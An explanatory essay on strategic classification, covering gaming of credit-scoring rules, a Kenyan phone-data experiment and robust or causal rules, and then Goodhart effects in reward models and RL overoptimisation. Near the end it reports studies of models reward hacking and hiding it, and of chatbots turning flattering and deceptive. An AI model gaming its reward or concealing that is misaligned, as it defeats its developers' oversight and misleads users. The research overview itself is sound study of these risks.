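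This restores the lender's accuracy, but every borrower now pays to manipulate a score that the lender will adjust back down. The result also depends on borrowers manipulating their scores by one fixed amount. When they can choose how much to manipulate and each extra point costs more than the last, the optimal model is close to the stable one.

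## Phone data in Kenya and rules that expect gaming

Strategic classification takes its name from a 2016 paper by Moritz Hardt and three other computer scientists. In their model, a decision-maker first publishes a rule f, which equals 1 for people who are accepted and 0 for everyone else. A person with features x then moves to the features x′ that maximise

f(x′) − c(x, x′),

where c(x, x′) is the cost of getting from x to x′, on a scale where acceptance is worth 1. The move leaves the person's true label unchanged, so it is always gaming. The decision-maker knows the costs and picks the rule that will make the fewest errors after everyone has moved.

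Finding even a nearly optimal rule of this kind can be computationally intractable, but Hardt and colleagues gave an efficient method for some cost functions. A field experiment in Kenya later tested a similar approach on people who could earn money by gaming the rules.

### Raising the threshold

Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants with true scores from 0 to 99, ten at each score, and only those with 60 or more will repay. A loan is worth $200 to an applicant and each extra point costs $20 to fake, so people will fake up to ten points, assuming they do so even if they only break even. If the lender accepts everyone who shows a score of 60 or more, the 100 people with true scores from 50 to 59 will fake the points they need, and the lender will make 100 bad loans.

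If the lender raises the threshold to 70, someone with a true score of 59 would have to spend $220 to get a $200 benefit, so they won't. People with scores from 60 to 69 can still reach 70, so the lender accepts exactly the people who will repay.

| Threshold | Bad loans | Good applicants who have to fake points | What they spend in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100 | 0 | $0 |
| 65 | 50 | 50 | $3,000 |
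| 70 | 0 | 100 | $11,000 |

The lender gets its accuracy by making 100 people who deserved a loan anyway spend money to qualify. Someone with a true score of 60 has to spend the full $200 that the loan is worth.

Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, prove that the same method works with many features. They assume that the rule accepts anyone whose weighted sum of features reaches a threshold b, that no weight w_j is negative, and that raising feature j by one unit costs everyone the same amount α_j. If acceptance is worth β, the decision-maker should raise the threshold to

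b + β max_j (w_j / α_j).

The added term is the largest score increase that people would find worth making, which is ten points in the example. The new rule then makes the same decisions the old one would have made if nobody could respond to it.

This fails if some people can fake points more cheaply than others. Suppose half the applicants at each score pay $10 a point instead of $20, so they can afford to fake 20 points. With a threshold of 70, the lender makes bad loans to 50 of them, whose true scores are between 50 and 59. A threshold of 80 keeps those 50 out, but it also excludes 50 good applicants who pay $20 a point. Any threshold in between also produces 50 errors, and any threshold below 70 or above 80 produces more.

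### Paying people to look rich

Digital lenders in Kenya have apps that record how applicants use their phones and turn the records into credit scores. Around the time of the experiment, 27% of Kenyan adults had an outstanding digital loan. Some borrowers had learned to game the scores. One fraudster studied a lender's decisions for months using 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in a day and disappeared.

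For *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight worked with the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi, to build an app that imitated these products. Financial regulations prevented them from making loans, so they paid people according to what the app predicted about them, such as their income. In their plan in the AEA RCT Registry, a public record of economic experiments, they expected about 1,200 participants, but 1,557 took part. The app recorded over 1,000 features of phone use, including calls, texts, battery level and location.

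Participants received a new challenge every Wednesday and their payment a week later. In control weeks, they got a fixed payment and had no reason to change what they did. In other weeks, the researchers offered a randomly chosen amount for a single behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. Sometimes they deducted money instead.

In the last part of the experiment, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app classified them as high earners based on their phone use. Other challenges rewarded people for using their phones like an intelligent person or someone good with technology. The researchers had measured these traits beforehand, so they knew what each person should have received. Some participants were told only which trait the app was rewarding. Others also saw the formula in plain language, with a calculator that showed how much different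 numbers of calls or texts would earn.

### What it costs to change a habit

Björkegren and colleagues assumed that the cost of changing a behaviour rises with the square of the change. If someone naturally makes x₀ calls a week, then making x calls costs ½c(x − x₀)². A person who earns β for each call keeps adding calls until the next one costs as much as it earns, which gives

x − x₀ = β / c.

The random prices therefore let the researchers estimate c. If people respond strongly to a small payment, the behaviour is cheap to change.

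| Behaviour | Estimated c (cents per action squared) | Extra actions per week at one cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Different people who text the participant | 6.04 | 0.2 |

Some of these estimates are imprecise. In a simpler analysis of the same data, each cent of incentive produced about 25 extra texts, with a standard error of 16. Some participants also found it easier than others to change their behaviour. Those who rated their technical skills as advanced found it 9% easier, and those at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy as those at the 10th.

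### Two rules for predicting income

The researchers then trained two kinds of rule. For the ordinary rules, they used LASSO, a standard method that fits a weighted sum while keeping the number of features small, and assumed that people would keep using their phones as they had in the control weeks. For the robust rules, they chose the weights that would give the smallest error after people had responded to the rule. Each rule used at most three features, so that participants could read it on a small screen.

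| Behaviour | Weight in ordinary rule (cents) | Weight in robust rule (cents) |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Texts received | 0.065 | 0 |
| Texts sent or received in the evening | 0 | −0.121 |
| Calls made | 0.625 | 0.542 |

The robust rule puts much less weight on texts, but only slightly less on calls. To see why, let γ be a person's gaming ability, so that the response to a weight β is γβ/c. With a single feature, the person's payment is

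α + βx₀ + γβ²/c,

where α is a fixed amount. If γ were the same for everyone, the last term would be too, and the designer could simply subtract it from α. But gaming ability varies and the designer can't observe it, so the last term adds random error to the payments. The error grows with the square of the weight and shrinks as the behaviour becomes more expensive to change.

For someone with γ = 1, gaming the number of texts sent adds about 4.5 cents to the payment under the ordinary rule, but only 0.3 cents under the robust rule. The ordinary rule gives calls an even larger weight than texts, but gaming calls adds only 0.8 cents because they are about 14 times as costly to change. The designer can therefore keep most of the information in calls without encouraging much gaming.

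If gaming ability is related to the target, however, the robust method can put more weight on a feature that is easy to game. For example, people with good technical skills may both game more easily and earn more, in which case a large response is a sign of high income.

### What publishing the rule cost

The table shows the typical error in the payments, measured as the square root of the average squared error, across all the traits in the experiment.

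| | Ordinary rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Control weeks | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Rule kept secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Rule published | $4.64 | $4.13 |

When participants could see the formula, the robust rules' error was 11% lower than the ordinary rules', a gap that chance alone would produce about 2% of the time. The small gap between the secret rules could easily be due to chance, as could the gap for income alone, where the published robust rule had an error of $3.48 and the ordinary one $3.68.

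Publishing the ordinary rules increased their error by 23%. Moving from a secret ordinary rule to a published robust one would increase error by only 9.3%. Björkegren and colleagues conclude that robust rules reduce the increase in error from transparency by 59%, with a standard error of 19 percentage points. Compared with a secret robust rule, a published robust rule has about 11% more error.

Phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in income. When people used their phones as usual, paying everyone the average would have produced an error only about 1% larger than basing payments on phone data. For income, the experiment is therefore a better test of how much damage gaming does than of whether phone data are worth using.

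The average gain may also be larger than a designer should expect elsewhere. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) say in their online appendix that they chose traits partly because the two methods gave sufficiently different rules, and that such traits may be unusually sensitive to gaming. However, the published robust rules still had the smaller error, by $4.11 to $4.68, among participants whom the researchers had never paid for the behaviours in a given rule, so the gain does not come only from testing the rules on people who had helped to estimate the costs.

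### Did people respond as the model assumes?

When people could see the formula, 75% of the estimated changes in their behaviour were in the direction it rewarded, although only 17% were statistically significant. When the formula was secret, only 39% were in the rewarded direction. People who knew only that the app was meant to identify high earners were poor at guessing what high earners do with their phones.

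The assumption about costs held up fairly well. Responses were roughly proportional to the payment, as the squared cost implies, but they seemed weaker when the researchers deducted money. The model also simplifies by treating each behaviour separately, although paying people for missed incoming calls also led them to send more texts, perhaps to ask friends to ring. Most such side effects were too uncertain to use, so the researchers set them all to zero.

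The model was much less successful at predicting the size of a rule's error. It predicted an error of $7.78 for the published ordinary rules, but the actual error was $4.64. Its prediction for the robust rules, $4.02, was close to the actual $4.13. Björkegren and colleagues suggest that the method works by steering the designer away from rules that are easy to game, and that precise cost estimates may not be essential.

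A survey partly supports this. The researchers asked 171 people, mostly American online workers, to guess how Kenyans would respond to payments for various behaviours. The guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the experimental costs. In simulations, a robust rule for income based on the guesses achieved about four-fifths of the improvement achieved by one based on the experiment. A rule for intelligence based on the guesses brought no improvement.

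The evidence therefore supports a model in which people respond to incentives they understand and the designer knows roughly how hard gaming is, but not one in which gaming is equally hard for everyone. When the researchers removed the unexplained differences in gaming ability from their model, it predicted the performance of published rules no better than a model with no gaming.

The experiment also does not test part of Hardt's model, because payments rose smoothly with each call or text. When a loan depends on a threshold, an applicant just below it can gain the whole loan with a small change, but even a large change may gain nothing for someone far below it.

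### Underusing the data

A designer who expects gaming should give a manipulable feature less weight than would best fit the data people produce in response to the rule. Frankel and Kartik show in *Improving Information* that the optimal rule is flatter than the stable rule that retraining can settle on, so it reacts less to differences in the data.

A simple example shows why. Suppose a person's natural behaviour equals the target exactly, and the target has a variance of 1. Gaming ability also has a variance of 1, is unrelated to the target, and adds β times itself to the behaviour when the rule gives that behaviour a weight of β. If the designer adjusts the fixed payment to remove the average effect of gaming, the average squared error is

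(1 − β)² + β⁴.

The first part is the cost of ignoring some of the real differences between people, and the second is the noise that gaming adds.

| How the designer chooses the weight | Weight | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Fits it to behaviour before anyone responds | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Retrains until it stops changing | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Minimises error after people respond | 0.59 | 0.29 |

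The first rule is no better than giving the data no weight. The last rule is the best, but it is hard to stick to because once people have responded to a weight of 0.59, the best fit to their behaviour is 0.74. If the designer switches to 0.74, people game more and the error rises to 0.37.

Gamba and Hennesy found that when every borrower can raise a score by the same fixed amount, a lender may do best to give a manipulable feature *more* weight. Here borrowers differ in their ability to game the score, so a larger weight makes the data less informative.

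Frankel and Kartik distinguish designers who can commit to a rule, such as a search engine or a government programme, from competitive markets such as lending. A lender that deliberately underuses credit scores could lose good customers to a competitor that uses them fully. Frankel and Kartik therefore say the flatter rule might require government policy or collusion in such markets.

Retraining works less well than committing to a robust rule, as earlier work on performative prediction would suggest. When Björkegren and colleagues simulated retraining with their estimates from Kenya, the retrained rules came close to the robust ones after about four rounds and then got worse. The rules for predicting intelligence ended up worse than if they had never been retrained. In another simulation, with numbers chosen to make gaming severe, an ordinary rule's average squared error rose from 0.25 to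 about 4,200 when people responded, compared with about 7 for the robust rule. Retraining the ordinary rule produced two bad rules in alternation.

### When the effort is real

All these examples involve gaming. But an applicant can also improve, for instance by paying off debts or finishing a course.

Kleinberg and Raghavan studied how to design rules that encourage useful effort instead of gaming. Suppose an hour of study adds two points to a student's exam mark and one to the homework mark, while an hour of copying adds three points to homework and nothing to the exam. If the exam has weight w and homework has weight v in the final grade, an hour of study adds 2w + v to the grade and an hour of copying adds 3v, so studying is better whenever w is greater than v. But if copying raised both marks by more than study did, no positive weights would make studying the better choice, and the teacher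 would need a different measure.

The teacher in this example knows what studying and copying do, but a designer who has only past data usually doesn't know the effects of the behavior a rule would reward. Miller, Milli and Hardt argued in 2020 that designing rules to encourage improvement requires knowledge of cause and effect. In the Kenyan data, high earners made more calls. This correlation could exist because calls bring in business or because people with money can afford more airtime. Encouraging people to make more calls would raise their incomes only in the first case. To find out which is true, the designer would have to run an experiment, changing how many calls people make and then measuring their incomes.

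How strict a rule should be depends on whether applicants who raise their scores in response to it also become more likely to repay. Suppose again that 1,000 applicants have scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. Nobody with a score below 40 will repay, everybody above 60 will, and between those scores the chance of repayment rises steadily from 0 to 100%. Applicants are willing to raise their scores by up to 20 points.

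| Threshold | Errors if people fake the points | Errors if people earn the points |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 200 | 125 |
| 60 | 100 | 0 |
| 70 | 50 | 25 |

If nobody could change their score, a threshold of 50 would be best, with 50 errors. If people can fake points, the lender does best with a threshold of 70. If they have to earn the points, 60 is best, because everyone with a score from 40 to 60 improves to 60 and then repays. People with scores in the forties can't reach a threshold of 70, and some of them would have repaid.

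Shrivastava and colleagues prove that, for a single feature where a higher value always means a better chance of success, the thresholds always fall in this order, though some of them may coincide. They also prove a more general result, which requires three assumptions:

- The chance of success depends on a weighted sum of the features, with no negative weights, and never falls as that sum rises.
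- Each feature has a fixed cost per unit, as in their result on raising the threshold.
- People who reach new feature values have the same chance of success as those who already had them.

Under these assumptions, the rule that is best when people only game makes no more errors than the rule that is best when people never respond, even if the responses are partly real. Shrivastava and colleagues therefore recommend the gaming rule to a designer who can't find out how outcomes will change. In the table, 70 does better than 50 in both columns.

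The third assumption is the most doubtful. Under it, a Kenyan who starts making as many calls as a high earner would become just as likely to have a high income. The paper's tests don't check this assumption because they simulate people's responses, mostly using real data sets. The theorem also concerns the best possible rules, and trained rules can do worse. On data about law students, an existing method designed to account for gaming misclassified 30% of people, compared with 5% for an ordinary classifier.

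### Rules based on causes

Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, separate causal features, which affect the outcome, from spurious ones, which predict it only because some unobserved factor influences both. For their first result, they assume that the causal features and the unobserved factor together determine the outcome through a continuous score, which never falls as the causal features improve. They assume too that a limited improvement could make anyone whose outcome is in doubt certain to succeed, and that the effort a change takes is given by a standard measure of distance. Some rule that uses only causal features will then make no errors if people are willing to make a large enough improvement, and it will still make none if they are willing to do more.

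With the threshold of 60, suppose the unobserved factor is help from relatives, which decides whether someone with a score of 45 repays. An applicant who improves to 60 would repay without it. If people were willing to improve by only ten points, those with scores between 40 and 50 would stay below 60, and the lender would reject some who would have repaid.

For their second result, they drop the assumption that the outcome is certain and suppose that the designer has data only from before anyone responded. The error of the best causal rule then stays below a fixed limit, however much people change their features. The limit is the uncertainty about the unobserved factor plus the uncertainty that remains about the outcome once the features are known. The error of a rule that also uses spurious features has no such limit, but that rule may predict better while people are not responding much,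 because spurious features carry information about the unobserved factor. In Kenya, a designer who kept only causal features might have had almost nothing left to predict income with.

Góis and colleagues also ask when applicants benefit from a rule that takes their responses into account. If applicants care only about being accepted, they lose from it, because fewer of them qualify and those who do often pay more. But a person who gets a loan and defaults may lose a home. Let δ be the value of acceptance and δ₂ the later loss from being accepted and failing. Applicants as a group gain from the switch to the stricter rule if

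δ₂ > (C + δ(A + B)) / (I + B),

where C is their total extra spending, A is the number of good applicants who lose their acceptance, B is the number of bad applicants whom the rule now rejects, and I is the number who switch from gaming to real improvement. Suppose acceptance is worth $200, C is $600, A is 5, and B and I are both 10. The applicants then gain if a default costs them more than $180. This is less than the value of acceptance, so the group can be better off even though each person would still prefer a loan followed by a default to no loan.

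Sharma and Sun (2025), in *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents*, study the case where people respond to a rule by really changing. They find that cautious rules do well because the two kinds of mistake have different consequences. If a rule wrongly rejects someone, that person may still be able to improve enough to pass. But if it wrongly accepts a certain kind of applicant, others can become that kind and pass without being qualified. Their main theorem gives the conditions under which a learner can find a good rule within a given family, whatever improvements people can make and whatever the data look like. The family must have limited complexity (a finite VC dimension), and for any set of examples that includes at least one rejection, it must contain a most cautious rule that fits them, meaning one that accepts only people whom every other fitting rule in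 the family also accepts.

Their measure of error does not count effort by people who were already qualified. By that standard, a school's admission rule could be perfect even if it made every qualified pupil take an unnecessary course first.

### Keeping the rule secret

A designer could also try to prevent gaming by keeping the rule secret. In Kenya, secrecy worked better than publishing a robust rule, since even the ordinary rules had an error of only $3.78 when secret. It also required no experiment to estimate the costs of gaming. Uncertainty can discourage gaming further if people dislike risk, since they may not want to spend money on changes that might not count.

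But the conditions of the experiment favoured secrecy. Each challenge lasted less than a week, and nobody received a secret challenge for a trait after seeing its published formula. Real applicants have longer to experiment and can share what they learn. The fraudster with the 30 SIM cards worked out a secret rule by trial and error, and a lender may not notice such gaming until the loans go bad.

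People can also guess which facts matter from the questions they are asked. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an earlier version of the Kenya paper, describes an Indonesian study in which adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to under-report owning one by 16% in a later survey. In Colombia, local officials learned the formula that decided who qualified for aid, and the manipulation that followed amounted to 7% of the national health and social security budget. The Colombian case is a good argument for keeping a formula secret if the secret can last, but it also shows how expensive a leak can be when the designer has not planned for gaming.

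Secrecy also disadvantages applicants, since those who are rejected can't check the reason or learn what to change. European data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions, so complete secrecy is hard to defend there.

Keeping a rule secret is least attractive when people can respond to it by improving. In the example where applicants earn their points, a secret threshold of 50 gives nobody a reason to aim for a particular score, and the lender makes 50 errors. With a published threshold of 60, the lender makes no errors, and 200 people become more likely to repay.

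A designer can also publish the features but not the formula. The car insurer in Jin and Vasserman's study did this, and its customers still drove more safely while monitored. In Kenya, publishing only the features would have encouraged people to make more calls.

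## Reward models and benchmarks in AI

An AI system can come to exploit a scoring rule without deciding to, unlike a loan applicant, who has to learn a rule and then decide whether to game it. This happens because training reinforces whatever behaviour raises the score. If the score is a proxy, that includes behaviour that raises the score without improving what it is meant to measure.

### From comparisons to a score

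Chatbot developers want good answers, but no formula measures how good an answer is. They therefore show people two answers to the same request and record which one they prefer. A *reward model* learns to predict these choices. It is usually a language model with an extra output that gives each answer a single number, r. In the standard version, the predicted probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

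1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If A and B have equal scores, the predicted probability that A is preferred is 50%. It rises to 73% if A scores one point more than B, and to 88% if A scores two points more. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The reward model is therefore a classifier that sorts pairs into "A preferred" and "B preferred", with people's choices as the labels.

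The developer then uses the score to choose answers or to train a language model. In *best-of-n sampling*, the language model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. In *reinforcement learning*, the developer repeatedly adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Both methods favor answers with unusually high scores, and the people who made the comparisons may have seen few answers like them.

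The label can also measure the wrong thing, as medical spending did when it was used to measure medical need. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth cites research suggesting that chatbots become flattering and deceptive because users like it. A more accurate reward model would not help, because it would just predict more accurately how much people like flattery.

### Choosing the highest score

Let V be an answer's true quality, X the reward model's error and U = V + X the score. If V and X are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, the expected quality of an answer with score u is

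E[V | U = u] = u · var(V) / (var(V) + var(X)).

If the variances are equal, an answer that scores u has an expected quality of u/2. An answer that scores 4 therefore has an expected quality of 2, and the other two points are luck. The score overstates quality, but an answer that scores 6 is still better on average than one that scores 4. This is the regressional type of Goodhart effect, and by itself it never makes further selection harmful. *Constructing Goodhart*, a post on the difficulty of modelling the law, also argues that a goal plus unrelated noise of constant size is still worth maximising.

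Rare but very large errors have a different effect from normally distributed ones. Suppose that true quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the reward model measures it exactly, except that one answer in 10,000 contains an odd phrase that earns it a score of 10 regardless of quality. The table shows the average true quality of the answer with the highest score. For normally distributed errors, this quality is given in standard deviations above the average answer, and V and X have equal variances.

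| Answers to choose from | Quality of winner, normal errors | Quality of winner, rare large errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.68 |
| 100,000 | 3.10 | 0.50 |

A developer who tested this reward model on a few hundred answers would probably find no fault in it. But the highest-scoring of 100,000 answers would almost certainly contain that odd phrase and be no better than an answer picked at random.

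### Why heavy tails matter

A distribution has a *heavy tail* if extreme values are much more common than they would be under a normal distribution. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains how this affects very high scores. In a normal distribution, fewer than 1% of the values at least four standard deviations above the mean are at least five above it. Because more extreme values are so much rarer, a very high score usually comes from quality and error both being fairly high if both are normally distributed. With heavy tails, it usually comes from one of them being enormous, and this is nearly always the error if its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of quality.

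*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies the correlation between the proxy and the target among the highest-scoring cases. When the proxy's errors are normally distributed, the correlation falls towards zero extremely slowly. When the target lies between 0 and 1 and the errors follow a power law, which has a much heavier tail, the correlation becomes negative, so a higher score among the top scorers is a sign of lower quality.

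The negative correlation arises because power-law errors tend to overshoot. If such an error has to be at least x, its expected size exceeds x by an amount proportional to x. A case of quality g needs an error of at least m − g to reach a high threshold m. Its expected score, given that it gets in, is

m + (m − g) / (β − 2),

where β describes how quickly large errors become rare. With m = 10 and β = 3.5, the worst cases that get in (g = 0) score 16.7 on average and the best (g = 1) score 16.0. The worst cases needed larger errors to qualify, and those errors overshot by more.

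El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough limit on how small a share of cases one can safely select with a proxy. If the correlation between proxy and target is ρ and the errors have heavy tails, selecting a smaller share than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. This limit is nearly half of all cases at a correlation of 0.9 and 14% at 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. If the errors are normally distributed, the limit at a correlation of 0.99 is about one case in 50 billion. A high correlation is therefore weak evidence that a proxy is safe to optimise, unless one also knows something about its largest errors.

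These limits are too pessimistic when the target also has a heavy tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that if the target's tail is heavier than the error's, the correlation between proxy and target among the top scorers approaches 1, so stricter selection makes the proxy more reliable. In one of their examples where the error has the heavier tail, harm appears only when someone selects about one case in four million.

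They also simulate a recommendation algorithm whose users come to ask for more of what they have already seen. The pre-launch test underestimates this effect, but its results still correlate at 0.8 with users' true satisfaction. Of 100,000 candidate algorithms, the one that scores highest in the test yields a true satisfaction of 986, compared with 56,539 for the one that satisfies users most. The example is deliberately simple, but it shows how a feedback loop can produce the rare, very large errors that make selection dangerous.

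As long as the error is independent of quality, even extreme selection gives results no worse than picking at random. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption. If quality and error are both normal and quality varies more, little changes. The correlation among the top scorers still vanishes, but quality keeps rising, which they call the benign case. They then construct an example in which large errors mostly go with low quality. There the expected quality of cases that score above m shrinks in proportion to

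1 / m^(b−1),

where a larger b means a *lighter* error tail. With b = 3, a threshold ten times as high cuts expected quality to a hundredth. With b = 4, it cuts it to a thousandth. Selection now drives quality to its minimum, and it does so faster when the tail is lighter, which is the opposite of what the independent case would suggest.

Dependence of this kind seems plausible for reward models, since bizarre answers are likely to be bad and unlike anything in the comparisons. But nobody can settle the matter by theory alone, and Majka and El-Mhamdi call for studies of how common heavy tails are in real applications. The tails probably differ by task. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* points out that a computer can check a formal mathematical proof efficiently, while people who rate a complicated plan may be badly wrong.

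### What the objective leaves out

A proxy can also fail without random error, because it measures only some of the things that matter. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a world with limited resources and several valuable attributes, each with a lowest possible level. A person cares about all the attributes but tells a robot to maximise a proxy that includes only some of them.

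Their first theorem is that if the process settles, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its lowest possible level. If one were higher, the robot could lower it and raise the proxy by spending the freed resources on one the proxy includes.

They illustrate the model with a website that ranks posts. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four levels can add up to at most 100. Suppose that the levels start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, a total of 16, that none can fall below zero, and that the algorithm maximises only the first two. If it raises those two together and lowers the others together, the total first rises to 20, when all four are at 5, so the proxy appears to work. The total then falls to 14.1, when the first two are at about 7.1 and the others are at zero.

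The second theorem gives a condition, *compactness*, under which such a process must become harmful. Compactness roughly means that no attribute can go to an extreme without either exceeding the available resources or pushing total value below any given level. If it holds, optimising any proxy that leaves something out eventually pushes total value below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

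Neth objects to that proviso. Suppose that value is x + y, the proxy is x, neither x nor y can be negative, and resources require 2^x + 2^y to be at most 20. Optimizing the proxy must end with y = 0 and x ≈ 4.25. The final value is then about 4.25, which is a loss only if the starting value was higher.

| Starting point | Value at start | Value when resources run out | Value at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
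| x = 3, y = 3 | 6 | 6.58 | 4.25 |
| x = 2, y = 2 | 4 | 6 | 4.25 |

In the third column, the optimiser is assumed to leave y unchanged until it must reduce y. Compactness holds in both rows, but someone who starts at (2, 2) ends up better off, because y cannot fall below zero. Neth also finds compactness too demanding, because it fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get, and a bad proxy can clearly harm people even then.

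Neth proposes two other conditions. *Minimal balance* requires that in the best achievable state, at least one unmentioned attribute is above its lowest level. Maximising the proxy then never gives the best result, which in this example is 6.64, when x and y are both about 3.32. *Actual balance* requires that some unmentioned attribute is now above its lowest level, and that every achievable state with that attribute at its lowest level is worse than the present one. Maximising the proxy then ends in a loss. Both starting points satisfy minimal balance, but only (3, 3) satisfies actual balance.

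Neth's conditions describe the problem better because they depend on what the proxy omits and on how good things already are. But actual balance comes close to assuming its conclusion. Given that optimisation drives unmentioned attributes to their lowest levels, it amounts to little more than the claim that the result would be worse than the present. It does raise the practical question of whether we could still be better off than now if an attribute we aren't measuring fell to its lowest level.

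*Constructing Goodhart* gives a reason to expect the answer to be no. A nail factory that has to maximise the number of nails can safely buy more machines, because this affects nothing else. If its nails are uselessly large, it can also use a smaller mould, which improves both their number and their size. But most factories have already made the improvements that nobody objects to. Only trade-offs remain, so making more nails means making them smaller or weaker. This may not be harmful at first, because the factory may have been making too few nails, but at some point it will be.

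Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's 1991 multitask model describes a closely related problem in economics. An employee divides effort between tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Strong rewards for the measured tasks draw effort away from the others, so the employer may do best to offer weak incentives or a fixed wage. An AI developer can similarly choose to optimise the proxy less.

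A proxy that includes everything relevant can still fail if it gives one thing slightly too much weight. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which an agent must pass through an intermediate state to reach its goal. The proxy differs from the true reward only by adding a twentieth of the goal's reward for each step the agent spends in that state. If the goal is worth 1,000 points and the agent can reach it once every 100 steps, pursuing it earns an average of 10 points a step. Waiting in the intermediate state earns 50 points a step, so an agent that maximises the proxy stays there and never reaches the goal.

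Results like these show what can happen, but not how often. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves that any misspecification, however small, allows some catastrophic proxy. It adds that the proxy in its proof is not natural, and that most natural proxies should do well if they meet a strict enough standard of agreement with people's values.

### Measuring overoptimisation

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how quickly Goodhart's law takes effect when a language model is optimised against a reward model. Asking people to judge every answer would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the "gold" model, and treated its scores as the true quality. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train and test smaller reward models with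 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each smaller reward model and tracked the gold score.

The gold score first rose and then fell, while the small model's own score kept rising. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the answers have moved from those of the original language model. The gold score was close to

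d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and
d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α describes the early gains and β the later losses. With best-of-n sampling, the score peaks at d = α/(2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the peak would be at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. The researchers had settled on the first formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

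Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the gold score and reduced its later decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Independent normal errors could not have produced the curves, because with such errors quality would have kept rising with the reward model's score.

The study used models from the GPT-3 generation. Its gold model had the same architecture as the models it was testing and was itself a proxy for human judgments, which are noisier and may go wrong in other ways. The same basic pattern appeared in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which examined methods that train a language model on the comparisons directly, with no separate reward model. It measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to human-written ones, and the formula for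 reinforcement learning fitted these results too. Less capable models relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length did not stop the decline and may have made it worse, perhaps because the optimisation shifted to other features.

Later research has looked at *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. Neth cites 2025 work by Chen and colleagues in which language models exploited flawed rewards in coding and problem solving and obscured that they were doing so. A developer who relies on a model's account of its reasoning could therefore miss the reward hacking.

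### When optimising harder does no harm

Optimizing harder for a proxy often does no damage, even when the proxy is wrong. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues trained agents in thousands of small simulated worlds, such as grids with a goal in one corner. For each world they drew a true reward at random and blended it in varying proportions with a second random reward to get ten proxies. As agents optimized harder for the proxy, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of about 30,400 cases. This share depends on how the researchers made their proxies, so it is no guide to how often chatbots or coding agents will get worse.

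Their explanation is geometric. Each possible behaviour is a point in a bounded region, and the true and proxy rewards are directions in it. If the angle between the two directions is less than 90 degrees, moving towards the proxy at first also improves the true reward. When the path reaches the edge of the region, it has to follow the edge, which may lead away from the true reward. The smaller the original angle, the less likely this is. Similarly, in Neth's example, value rises until resources run out and falls once the optimiser starts giving up y for x.

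In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a larger language model did not exploit the reward model more than a smaller one. The larger model, with 6 billion parameters, gained less from optimisation than the one with 1.2 billion because it was better to begin with. But its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both models are tiny by current standards.

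### Stopping early and other remedies

The simplest remedy is to stop optimizing the proxy before quality falls. In Neth's example, stopping when resources run out gives a value of 6.58 from the first starting point, close to the best possible 6.64. Knowing when to stop is difficult, since a developer who could measure quality exactly wouldn't need the proxy. Neth suggests that noticing whether things are getting better or worse may be enough. Even that is hard if the damage appears late or has several possible causes.

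Karwowski and colleagues found a stopping rule that does not require measuring the true reward during training. The developer sets an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, and training stops as soon as any true reward within that limit could start to fall. In their experiments, the rule prevented every decline. It also gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment, because in most cases the true reward would not have declined if training had continued. Such a rule makes sense where a decline would be very harmful. For a chatbot that writes birthday poems, the lost quality may be worse than the risk of a decline.

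Another common remedy is to penalise the language model for drifting too far from its original answers, measured by the KL divergence. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked like early stopping. It ended the process sooner but did not improve the gold score at any given divergence. They warn that this result may depend on their training details.

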